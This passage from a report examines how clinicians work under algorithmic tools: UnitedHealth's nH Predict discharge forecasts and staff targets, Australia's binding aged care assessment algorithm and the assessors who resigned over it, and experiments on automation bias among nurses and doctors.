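UnitedHealth's staff worked with a forecast instead of entitlement rules. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Many patients in these plans go from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth hired naviHealth to manage this care from July 2019 and bought the company in May 2020.

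NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses the records of about six million past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software looks for similar patients and produces a report with an expected length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it gave 17 days. Ross and Herman (2023), two reporters at the health news site STAT, describe this case in a series based on internal documents and interviews with staff, most of them anonymous.

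Even an accurate forecast of this kind makes a poor deadline. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, many stayed longer, and the sickest probably stayed longest. The physician Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias, also told the reporters that some past patients left because they could not pay or had bad insurance. A model trained on their records counts those early departures as normal recoveries. Ross and Herman found no published study that compared the tool's forecasts with what happened to patients.

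In 2022, according to the documents they obtained, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all a case manager's patients, not to each patient's stay. If the algorithm forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to just under 101 days.

The case manager with the 17-day patient had 27 people on the list that day. If each had been allotted 17 days, the total would have been 459 days, and the 1% target would have allowed fewer than five extra days for the whole group, compared with nearly 14 under the 2022 target. Under the 1% target, one patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would have used up the allowance unless others left early. The case manager could still argue for any individual patient, but each successful argument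 left fewer extra days for the others.

Former staff said that managers made employees who repeatedly tried to extend stays beyond the forecast explain themselves, and asked whether they needed retraining. A training document gave staff a reply to use when a nursing home nurse said that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to point out that the forecast was based on similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

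Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, is the only former case manager who spoke to STAT about the targets under her own name. She described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who still could not climb the stairs in his home when his forecast discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether staff had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. The nursing home's director of rehabilitation refused to try it.

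NaviHealth fired Lynch in spring 2023. She said it was because she had missed performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and had filed paperwork late, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal shows that missing the length-of-stay target could count against an employee when the company decided whether to keep her. Given the other reasons, it is not a clear example of someone losing a job for disagreeing with an algorithm.

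Physician reviewers also overruled staff. In 2021 employees complained in internal messages that reviewers had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although the employees had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. A supervisor answered that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". These staff still formed their own opinions rather than deferring to the algorithm. Several former employees thought it was useful for understanding a patient's likely needs and objected only to how managers applied it.

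UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson told the reporters that the 1% target was one of several measures, that missing it only led supervisors to look for reasons, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest response. It says that NaviHealth then employed about 2,000 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, and about 122 physician medical directors. According to the memorandum, a coordinator may approve care but not refuse it. If she can't tell whether Medicare's criteria cover a longer stay, she refers the case to a medical director, who decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the forecast to plan discharges and help schedule their reviews, but they set the dates using their clinical judgement.

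Some of the company's account is compatible with what the former staff said. A doctor may well have signed every refusal, while the target discouraged coordinators from approving more days or asking for them. But the two accounts conflict on how much a coordinator could do alone. The company says she can authorise a longer stay herself, whereas Lynch and two other former case managers told Ross and Herman that the company turned down most of their requests for extensions.

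If the documents and the former staff are right, nH Predict was officially advisory, but coordinators had to follow it in practice. Former staff who talk to reporters are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, so their accounts can't show how most of the 2,000 coordinators felt. The written targets are stronger evidence, because the company has explained them but not denied that they existed.

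NaviHealth's nurses and therapists also screened requests to admit patients to rehabilitation, and internal rules forbade them to approve certain groups, including most people who already lived in a nursing home. In November 2023 managers told them to drop these rules and use more of their own discretion. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee said, and now the company was suddenly "giving us freedom to approve stuff". NaviHealth said an internal review had prompted the change, not the growing attention from federal regulators.

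#### The Senate report and the lawsuit

In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee published a staff report on its investigation of Medicare Advantage insurers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the report found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, more than doubled its denial rate for care after a hospital stay once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

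The timing suggests that the algorithm may have raised the rate, but it arrived together with a new company, new staff and new procedures, any of which could have had the same effect. Care after a hospital stay also includes specialised rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. The figure is consistent with the former employees' accounts, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the forecast.

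Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege in the *Complaint* (2023) that the company set the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on care. UnitedHealth might therefore win by showing that a doctor made each decision, and the court might never have to rule on how much discretion the coordinators had.

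The case could still produce better evidence about the care coordinators than is now available. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined them since November 2017. The records would cover the years before and after UnitedHealthcare adopted the tool, and could show whether departing from the forecast damaged coordinators' careers. The court did not order the company to disclose the algorithm's data, rules or source code, so the records will be less useful for judging how good the forecasts were.

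A decision on the main question is some way off. In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved to September the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether the case can go ahead as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence so late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 4 September UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). The court issued another scheduling order two weeks later, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

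HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the 90% error rate often quoted from this lawsuit for nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 99.8% could be much lower.

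A federal report from June 2026 has the same limitation and a second one. It found that 19 insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals to admit people to skilled nursing facilities, but that people appealed only 18% of refusals, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The data also come from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. The report is a reason to doubt insurers' first decisions, but it doesn't test this algorithm.

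### Alerts and staffing scores in hospitals

A hospital alert usually prompts a nurse to do something extra, whereas the algorithms in Arkansas and at naviHealth limited the care a patient could get. Following a false sepsis alert may lead to an unnecessary blood test or antibiotic, while following a wrong funding level or discharge date may leave a patient without care. Hospitals therefore have a stronger justification for making nurses act on alerts, at least when the extra tests are cheap and safe.

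A hospital might let a nurse override a sepsis alert only if a doctor agrees. The nurse then has to find and persuade a doctor, and accept the blame if both are wrong. A nurse with five other patients may do the blood test the alert calls for because that is quicker, even if she is sure the alert is mistaken.

Staffing scores constrain nurses differently, because nurses still make their own clinical decisions but may have less time to carry them out. A hospital can use software to estimate how much nursing each patient needs, then use the estimates to decide how many nurses to put on a shift. A nurse who thinks a score is too low can spend more time with that patient, but she can't add a colleague to the shift.

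The available figures don't show how many American nurses work under each of these arrangements. *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, an opinion article by Nogueira and Gleason of the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing, cites a survey of 2,300 nurses by the country's largest nurses' union. Among those who worked where AI heavily directed care, 69% said the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew was right. The article says most could not override it but gives no percentage.

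The 69% applies to a subgroup, and the article doesn't give its size or explain how the union recruited the 2,300. Nurses who are worried about AI have more reason to answer a union's questions about it, which would push the figure up. "Override" could also mean silencing an alert, skipping a protocol, changing a staffing score or something else, and a nurse might be able to do the first but not the others. The survey is evidence that many nurses disagree with their software, but it doesn't show how many must follow it or whether the nurses or the software were right.

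Nogueira and Gleason also cite a McKinsey survey of 7,200 nurses, in which 61% said they could not trust AI's suggestions about what to do. This doesn't show whether the nurses had to follow those suggestions, since a nurse can distrust a tool she is free to ignore.

The article's most detailed example is of a nurse who was free to use her judgement. Maria, a home health nurse, received an alert that a patient with heart failure had gained three pounds and had high blood pressure. She hurried over and found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of eating his daughter's dumplings. After three false alarms in a month, she admitted that she had begun to delay her response while she worked out whether an alert was real. Her problem was too many false alarms. A rule forcing her to respond at once would have sent her on more wasted visits, but it might also have got her to the patient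 sooner when an alert was right.

### How these cases differ from a legal bar

In all of these settings, clinically trained staff supplied information or care, but someone else decided how much their disagreement would count. As with the IAT, this depended on the rules for using the software. Arkansas nurses had used an electronic questionnaire for years and still set the hours themselves, and former naviHealth staff said the same forecast had been a guide before UnitedHealth bought the company.

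How easily the compulsion can be removed depends on its source. NaviHealth's managers gave staff more discretion over admissions by issuing an instruction. Arkansas would have needed approval from a federal agency that had already said no. An Australian assessment organisation is more like Arkansas, because it can't give its assessors a power that the law doesn't allow them.

It also matters whether anyone more senior can overrule the algorithm. A naviHealth coordinator who lost an argument had at least made her case to a doctor with the authority to agree, even if the doctor didn't read her notes. In Australia, the delegate is also bound by the algorithm's result and can't raise the level, even if the assessor's reasons are convincing.

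When staff can override an algorithm but risk being disciplined for it, their requests, refusals and disciplinary records show how often they thought the algorithm was wrong. These records will understate the disagreement, because some people keep quiet to protect their jobs. If the law bars assessors from overriding the result, their disagreement may leave no record, so researchers have to ask them about it.

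Staff under a target also face a choice that bound assessors don't. Lynch could either press for more days and risk her job, or meet her target in a way she thought was bad for her patients. She described this as a moral crisis. An Australian assessor can't get someone a higher level by risking her job. She can make sure her answers are accurate, help the person ask for a review, or resign, as Aitken did.

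## What do the nurses and assessors who left their jobs say?

Few Australian assessors have explained publicly why they resigned. Apart from Mark Aitken, the nurse who quit after four months with the IAT, press reports describe only two or three others. For *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, published by the aged care news service The Weekly SOURCE, Egan (2025) interviewed two who asked to stay anonymous to protect their future careers. HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) draws on a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, and mentions an unnamed clinical assessor who resigned in protest. This could be Aitken.

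| Former assessor | Background | Time of leaving | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan's two interviewees | More than 20 years' clinical experience each; professions not stated | By July 2025 | Workload, poor training, telephone assessments, delegates who lowered their recommendations |
| Mark Aitken | Registered nurse for 39 years | Four months after starting with the tool | No permission to correct results he thought wrong |
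| The assessor in the ABC's report | Not stated | By March 2026 | No power to adjust results |

The law changed between these departures. Egan's article appeared on 30 July 2025, three months before the IAT's results became binding. She later reported that the tool had replaced an older form in July 2024. Assessors used it from then on, but a person still decided the funding until November 2025. Her two interviewees therefore can't have left because they lost the power to override the tool, so their resignations are not evidence about the effects of losing it.

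### Overruled by a delegate, then by a rule

Both interviewees said that delegates, officials who had not been in the room for the assessment, often approved less care than they had recommended. Both felt that the new assessment system was downgrading their clinical skills, although at that point a person was overruling them rather than an algorithm.

Egan doesn't report how often this happened, and no independent reviewer compared the recommendations with the delegates' decisions. Some delegates may have been right. A delegate who reads many assessments can notice that one assessor is more generous than her colleagues, which the assessor can't easily see for herself.

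One provider's experience doesn't fit the complaint well. Adrian Morgan, who manages the Queensland home care company Flexi Care, wrote that before November 2025 virtually none of its clients' reassessments ended in a rejection. Egan reports him saying that 37% of the company's requests for a higher level had failed since then. If delegates were frequently lowering recommendations in early 2025, we might expect Flexi Care to have noticed. But its clients are a small part of one state, and a delegate could also have granted a smaller increase than the assessor wanted, which a provider wouldn't count as a rejection.

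An assessor who resigned in 2025 because delegates kept cutting her recommendations would no longer have that complaint if she came back. The algorithm's result now binds delegates too, but she would no longer recommend a level herself.

Aitken and the clinical assessors in the ABC's report both complain about this later arrangement. One of those assessors, who resigned, compared the process to "Russian roulette". According to HelloCare, the assessors couldn't adjust a score even when they believed the person needed a higher level of care.

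The comparison fairly describes what the assessor could see, although the software is not random. She might visit two people who seemed equally frail, see them receive very different levels, and have no way of finding out which answer had caused the difference. A carer wrote in an online forum that both parents had survived strokes and had similar impairments, but a telephone assessment put one at level 2 while the other received level 7. A relative's impression that two people have similar needs is weak evidence of an error, but it helps explain why the results can look random to people who see only the outcome.

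Some staff also felt that the department had misled them. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) quotes someone who worked as both an assessor and a delegate and posted in the same forum, a Facebook group for home care workers and clients. "As a clinician I cannot simply override an outcome," this person wrote, although training in May 2025 had promised the option. The department's guidance from that month did include an override, so the complaint is accurate.

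The writer did not mention resigning, which suggests that someone could share Aitken's objection, feel deceived as well, and carry on working. People stay for many reasons, such as a mortgage, a shortage of other clinical jobs nearby, or the belief that a worse assessor would replace them, so staying can't be counted as approval of the tool.

### Two visits a day, or none

Many of the complaints from Egan's interviewees were about workload and training rather than algorithms. Their employers expected two assessments a day, even when the assessor had to drive hundreds of kilometres. Two three-hour assessments of people with complex needs, plus 300 kilometres of driving at highway speed, take about nine hours, not including the write-up. The interviewees also described the online training as burdensome and the buddy systems, which pair new assessors with experienced ones, as inadequate.

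The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Inquiry into Aged Care Service Delivery* (2025), a submission to a Senate inquiry, quotes an employer's account of the same months. The employer, a not-for-profit organisation with physiotherapists working as clinical assessors, had hired 15 extra assessors in the two months before the government postponed Support at Home. It had given each of them 38 hours of training, some of which was wasted when the content changed. The postponement also cost it an A$250,000 incentive payment it had expected in June.

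To stay solvent, the organisation stopped recruiting and completed far more assessments each month than its contract required. It also moved assessors onto reviews of existing support plans, for which it received no funding. It reported that its staff were suffering from burnout, job uncertainty and fatigue from constant changes and retraining.

The organisation was 18 assessors short at the time, which it blamed on the postponement and its own hiring freeze. Its submission doesn't say how many assessors had quit. The organisation also had a reason to stress its difficulties, since it was short of money and the inquiry was examining the delay that had caused the shortage.

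One item in its list, that assessors were demoralised by "a lack of community services to refer to", is closer to Aitken's complaint. On 31 March 2025, 87,597 people were waiting for a home care package at the level already approved for them. An assessor could judge someone's needs correctly, persuade the delegate to agree, and then spend her time searching for a stopgap because the approved help wasn't available yet. Restoring the override today would not solve this problem, because authority over the decision gave assessors little control over what happened to the client.

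Telephone assessments troubled the interviewees too. Some organisations had moved all their assessments to telephone or video to clear backlogs, and Egan had earlier reported on an older couple who were asked during a call to assess each other's care needs. On a call like that, a clinician with 20 years' experience misses much of what they would notice in person, even when bound by an algorithm's result.

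One organisation that worked only by telephone or online also required assessors to sign the Application for Care form on clients' behalf. The form allows this only in "exceptional circumstances", so assessors had to choose between following their employer's instruction and following the form.

The department replied that most assessments since December 2024 had taken place face to face, that organisations had targets for this, and that assessors had to "make additional effort" to keep up the quality of remote ones. The department and the interviewees could both be right, because most assessments nationally could include a home visit even if a few organisations never visited anyone, and staff of those organisations would be the most likely to complain. The department expected the extra effort to come from assessors, who according to Egan's interviewees had no time for it.

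One of the two told Egan in mid-2025, before the algorithm had set anyone's funding, that "there are people that are going to die." The prediction was about the whole assessment system, and the article doesn't link any death to it.

### Who is responsible for a wrong result

An assessor who can't change the result may still have to answer for it. She is usually the only official the older person has met, and the algorithm works only from her answers. When the national press took up complaints about the tool, the department attributed incorrect results to the human assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The independent MP Monique Ryan said this "missed the point". The article is openly hostile to the department, but the department's argument has some basis, since a wrong answer can produce a wrong level.

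The argument doesn't cover cases where an assessor records everything correctly and the resulting level is still too low. The older person being assessed can't tell whether a wrong entry or a bad rule caused the low level, and may blame the assessor either way.

The assessor and delegate quoted by HelloCare said that some assessors entered clinically inaccurate information and that this affected the outcome, but refused to blame them or the software and objected instead to the lack of an override. That makes sense, because a delegate can see that a level is wrong and suspect why, but still be unable to set the right one.

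This burden is a plausible reason for resigning, especially for registered clinicians, who are used to answering personally for their decisions. But the published accounts are mainly about powerlessness, workload and the treatment of clients, and they contain little direct evidence that fear of blame made people leave.

### The minister's account of the job

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, rejects the idea that the assessor's role has shrunk. He told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it, and that assessors use clinical judgement and communication skills to complete the tool. In June he said there were people "at every single step" of the process (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth*, 2026). He said the old system had been slow and inaccurate and had produced very unfair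 outcomes.

Minister Rae was more precise in July. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he called the IAT "a holding place" for clinical data that qualified assessors collect, usually in the person's home. An automated component then applies the Aged Care Rules. He called the assessors' part "subjective" and the application of the rules "objective". But the designers reportedly built experts' clinical opinions into the rules, so the division is less clear than he suggested.

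Rae and the people who resigned agree almost completely on how the assessment works. They disagree about whether examining a person and supplying the answers counts as clinical judgement. Tanner's definition of clinical judgement also includes deciding what to do, and under that definition Aitken has the stronger argument.

HelloCare reports that in March, when an interviewer asked whether an algorithm could reflect each person's circumstances, Rae attributed talk of a removed override to a "misunderstanding". His answer is hard to reconcile with the talking points his department had prepared in October 2025.

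He also pointed out that people had asked for only 800 reviews out of more than 180,000 assessments since November, or about 0.4%. That figure and Aitken's claim that he disagreed with the tool eight times out of ten measure different things, because only the older person's side can ask for a review, and an assessor's disagreement isn't counted. Assessors could have disagreed with one result in ten, or more than 18,000 results, and there could still have been only 800 reviews. Many clients are frail, don't know what level their assessor had in mind, and have 28 days to ask for a review. Aitken's rate is also only one man's estimate.

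By October the government's tone had changed. After the Ombudsman's report, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, said they had heard that the system "isn't always getting it right". They promised to consider the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to Orange City Life, and said an independent review of how assessments are done would appear in the first half of 2027. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, replied that the government couldn't claim a qualified human was in control while forbidding that human to override the result.

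### How many have left

No published turnover rate appears to exist for Australian aged care assessors, before or after November 2025. HelloCare wrote in February 2026 that an "ethical crisis" was driving workers away, but gave no number. Its evidence was posts in a Facebook group where dissatisfied people are likely to gather.

The nearest figures are old and concern other staff. The Weekly SOURCE's *29% staff turnover vs 7.5%* cites a 2020 workforce census which found that 34% of home care workers, and 30% of the registered nurses among them, had left their roles in the previous 12 months. The rate across all Australian industries was 7.5% in 2021. Explanations offered for the high turnover included poor pay, the pressure of compliance work and training requirements.

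If assessors left at the same rate as those nurses, an organisation with 100 assessors would lose about ten every four months, with or without a binding algorithm. Assessors may well stay longer than nurses who provide hands-on care, so the number could be much lower. Even so, three or four resignations across the country, however well explained, are far too few to suggest that more people than usual are leaving.

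A rise in 2025 would have been hard to interpret anyway. On 9 December 2024 a new workforce replaced the previous assessment workforces, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System workforce*. Until then, state and territory teams had done some of the assessments and contracted regional services had done the rest. HelloCare (2025) reported that private organisations and state governments held the contracts afterwards, and that some of them also sold aged care. Critics saw a conflict of interest in letting a company assess people whose care it might provide. An assessor who resigned in those months might have done so because of a new employer, a longer drive or the conflict of interest, rather than the algorithm.

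The department holds the contracts, so it could find out more fairly easily. Monthly resignation figures from each organisation, for a year on either side of 1 November 2025, would show whether departures rose when the results became binding. Comparing organisations with heavy and light caseloads would help to separate the effect of the rule from that of overwork. Exit interviews would add people's reasons, although those who hope to work in the sector again may hold back criticism.

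The public accounts show that at least one very experienced nurse worked under the binding result, found that he couldn't accept it, and left. He described a grievance that a staff survey about workload or pay might have missed. A few accounts can't show how common that grievance is, because journalists look for people with a strong story, and a former assessor who was content with the tool and left for family reasons has no reason to contact one.

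### Autonomy and moral distress

Moral distress is what someone feels when she believes she knows the right thing to do but something outside her control prevents it. A lighter caseload might cure ordinary exhaustion, but a nurse with one client a day could still feel moral distress if she had to pass on a funding level she was sure would leave him unsafe. Moral distress also differs from moral uncertainty, in which a nurse doesn't know what would be right.

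Aitken's situation and the moral crisis that Amber Lynch described at naviHealth both closely fit the definition of moral distress. Egan's interviewees seem to have felt something similar about assessing vulnerable people by telephone, though the obstacle for them was an employer's policy. A binding algorithm is one of several causes of moral distress, and assessors faced others before they had to follow one.

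Researchers on the aged care workforce treat autonomy as a reason people stay or leave. ARIIA, an Australian centre for aged care research, lists job control and autonomy among the influences on retention. It defines them as being able to use professional judgement and make decisions about daily tasks, such as how best to respond to a particular resident's needs, and having control over shifts and workload.

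That breadth makes the finding hard to apply here. Before November 2025, an assessor with a quota of two visits a day had little control over her workload but some influence over her clients' funding. After that date she lost that influence, whether or not her quota changed. A survey that combines both kinds of control into one autonomy score could show that low scorers are more likely to leave, but not which loss mattered to them. The finding is also harder to apply because ARIIA's example is about responding to a resident from day to day, while an assessor may see a person only once.

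ARIIA's *About workforce retention* also explains that researchers measure retention in widely different ways, including job satisfaction, intentions to stay or leave, and actual turnover. Intentions are easier to study because a single questionnaire can ask about them, but many people who intend to leave never do. A single questionnaire also can't establish whether dissatisfaction with the job came before the decision to leave. A nurse who has already decided to go may judge her job more harshly, and report less autonomy and more distress than she would have a year earlier.

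A convincing test would measure assessors' distress and autonomy while they are still in the job, measuring the power to decide funding separately from control over hours, and then record who resigns. No study of assessors bound by the IAT seems to have done this, which is unsurprising because the rule is only a year old. It is reasonable to expect from the general research that some assessors will leave because of the rule, but that research gives no basis for estimating how many.

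The average skill of assessors may depend as much on who leaves as on how many leave. Of the three former assessors whose backgrounds are public, two had more than 20 years of clinical experience and one had 39. Reporters may have preferred experienced sources, so these three may not be typical of those who left. But clinicians who trust their own judgement have the most reason to resent a rule that disregards it, and they may also find it easiest to get other work. If novices replace them, average skill will fall even though no individual has lost any ability. Researchers who compared the whole workforce before and after the ban could easily mistake that fall for skill lost through disuse.

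## How often do nurses follow wrong advice when they are free to reject it?

Aitken trusted his own judgement over the algorithm's in most cases. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many nurses are less sceptical of a machine's advice than he was, even when they can reject it without giving a reason. In the study that measured this most directly, nurses agreed with wrong advice about four times in ten, though some of them would have made the same mistake unaided.

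In the largest of these experiments, at Ohio State University, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitor patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they rated the emergency patients high and the others low.

Every case included the patient's demographic details, vital signs and lab results. In one condition, participants saw only this data. In the others, they also saw an AI-generated percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

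*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the score reflects how well a nurse's ratings separate emergency patients from stable ones. If she gives emergency patients an average of 8 without AI and stable patients an average of 4, a 60% improvement would widen the gap from 4 points to 6.4. A 100% loss would close the gap, and a 120% loss would leave her slightly more worried about the stable patients than about the emergency patients.

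In this experiment, the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When those cases came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently got them wrong, even though the evidence against the prediction was on the screen. This is a serious problem for hospitals' frequent argument that advisory software is justified because a nurse will catch its mistakes.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, and annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong, not that they were lazy or deliberately left the decision to it.

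Students made up 97% of the participants in this experiment, and they took part through a course activity with no real patient at risk. The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, and the experiment can't show how often a hospital's software would be that wrong. It also doesn't measure how often nurses follow bad advice, because participants rated their concern and never had to accept or reject advice.

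### A rate from photographs of wounds

Researchers can measure how often nurses follow wrong advice by giving them a task with a yes-or-no answer. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to decide whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, which is skin damage from prolonged moisture, at the wound's edge. Participants first judged six images without advice, then six with an AI recommendation beside each. The researchers had made half of the recommendations wrong. Participants knew that they would get advice but not that it could be incorrect.

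The nurses agreed with 39.4% of the wrong recommendations and the physicians with 37.5%. The researchers counted "not sure" as half an agreement, but their findings were the same with another scoring method.

Some of this agreement is not automation bias, because some nurses would have misjudged the photograph without the advice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites a related study by the same German group in which people judged such images correctly 79.3% of the time without help. At that rate, about 21% of the answers would have been wrong without the advice, and the wrong advice added roughly 19 percentage points. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different sets of images.

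*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, a later analysis by Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), covers 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses on the same kind of task. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with right advice as with wrong advice. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a nurse who is right 60% of the time with wrong advice would be right about 94% of the time with right advice. Introducing the AI brought no clear gain over the participants' unaided performance, which isn't surprising because the researchers had made it wrong half the time.

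In the first analysis, physicians agreed with wrong advice significantly less often than nurses, by about nine percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for training, gender and other factors. In the 2026 analysis, profession made no significant difference to accuracy. The two papers come from the same group and may share many participants, so they can't settle whether nurses are more likely than physicians to follow wrong advice.

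The task may also put nurses at a disadvantage. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an experiment in which 59 of the 68 participants were registered nurses, although nurses don't ordinarily make all primary care diagnoses or prescribe treatment independently. Its authors acknowledge that this mismatch may have affected how much the nurses trusted and relied on the AI. Nurses who are unsure whether a decision is theirs to make have a reason to accept help with it. Examining wounds is closer to ordinary nursing work, so the German figures are more useful here.

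Experiments that give nurses wrong advice during triage, when they decide who needs to be seen first, are hard to find. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed emergency nurses in several hospitals about whether they intended to use AI triage. Nurses who felt safe to use the system, question it and report concerns had more favourable attitudes towards it. Their answers don't show what they would do if the AI ranked a patient wrongly.

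None of these rates predicts the behaviour of assessors bound by the IAT, whose disagreement can't change the level. But they suggest that assessors can't be relied on to object when a level is wrong. If assessors resembled the nurses in Germany, a good share of wrong levels would look right to them, and they wouldn't complain about those levels or use an override if they had one. The comparison is loose, because experts can check the answer for a wound photograph, while an assessor forms a view of someone's needs over several hours and then sees a funding level.

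### Doctors who could ignore the chatbot

Doctors also follow wrong advice, even after training in how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

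Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These are averages over all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three faulty cases was about twice as large.

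About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because the doctors chose whether to look, the trial is closer to everyday use than one where a recommendation is already on the screen. But every doctor had access to some version of the AI's advice, so the trial can't show whether partly faulty advice was worse than none.

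An experiment on mammograms found much larger losses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

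The run of ten correct suggestions makes this test harsher than the German one, and probably more realistic. A hospital is unlikely to keep a tool that is wrong half the time, so nurses will mostly see errors after a long run of good advice.

### What raises or lowers the rate

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in clinical software. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of its frequency, causes and possible remedies. Kücking and colleagues cite that review as finding that experience offers some protection, and they list trust in the system, self-confidence, task difficulty, mental load and time pressure as other influences.

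In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI decision support. The tools improved decisions in some cases but not others, often for unclear reasons.

People are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. All three conditions are common on a ward. The German researchers removed time pressure and competing tasks from their experiment, so nurses on a busy shift might follow wrong advice more than 39% of the time. Assessors expected to fit in two long visits a day are under similar pressure when they have to check something.

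People who are skilled at the particular task seem to follow wrong advice less often. In the German study, participants with certified wound care training agreed with 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, while those without it agreed with 45.8%. Participants who had done better on the first six images were also better at resisting wrong advice.

General experience is less certain to help. The Ohio State researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. This fits the mammogram results, where experience helped on average but very experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior nurses will spot the AI's errors.

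Tajima has tried to put numbers on how experience and task difficulty combine for nurses. His paper is a simulation, so no nurse took part. He calculates reliance, the probability that a clinician follows the AI, as

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

where A is the AI's accuracy from 0 to 1, E is years of experience divided by ten, and C is the difficulty of the task from 0 to 1. A new nurse on the hardest task with a 90% accurate tool has a reliance of about 0.94. Multiplying this by the tool's 10% failure rate gives a predicted error rate of 9.4%. If the tool is only 70% accurate, her predicted error rate is about 26%, while a nurse with ten years' experience on an easy task has a rate of about 14%.

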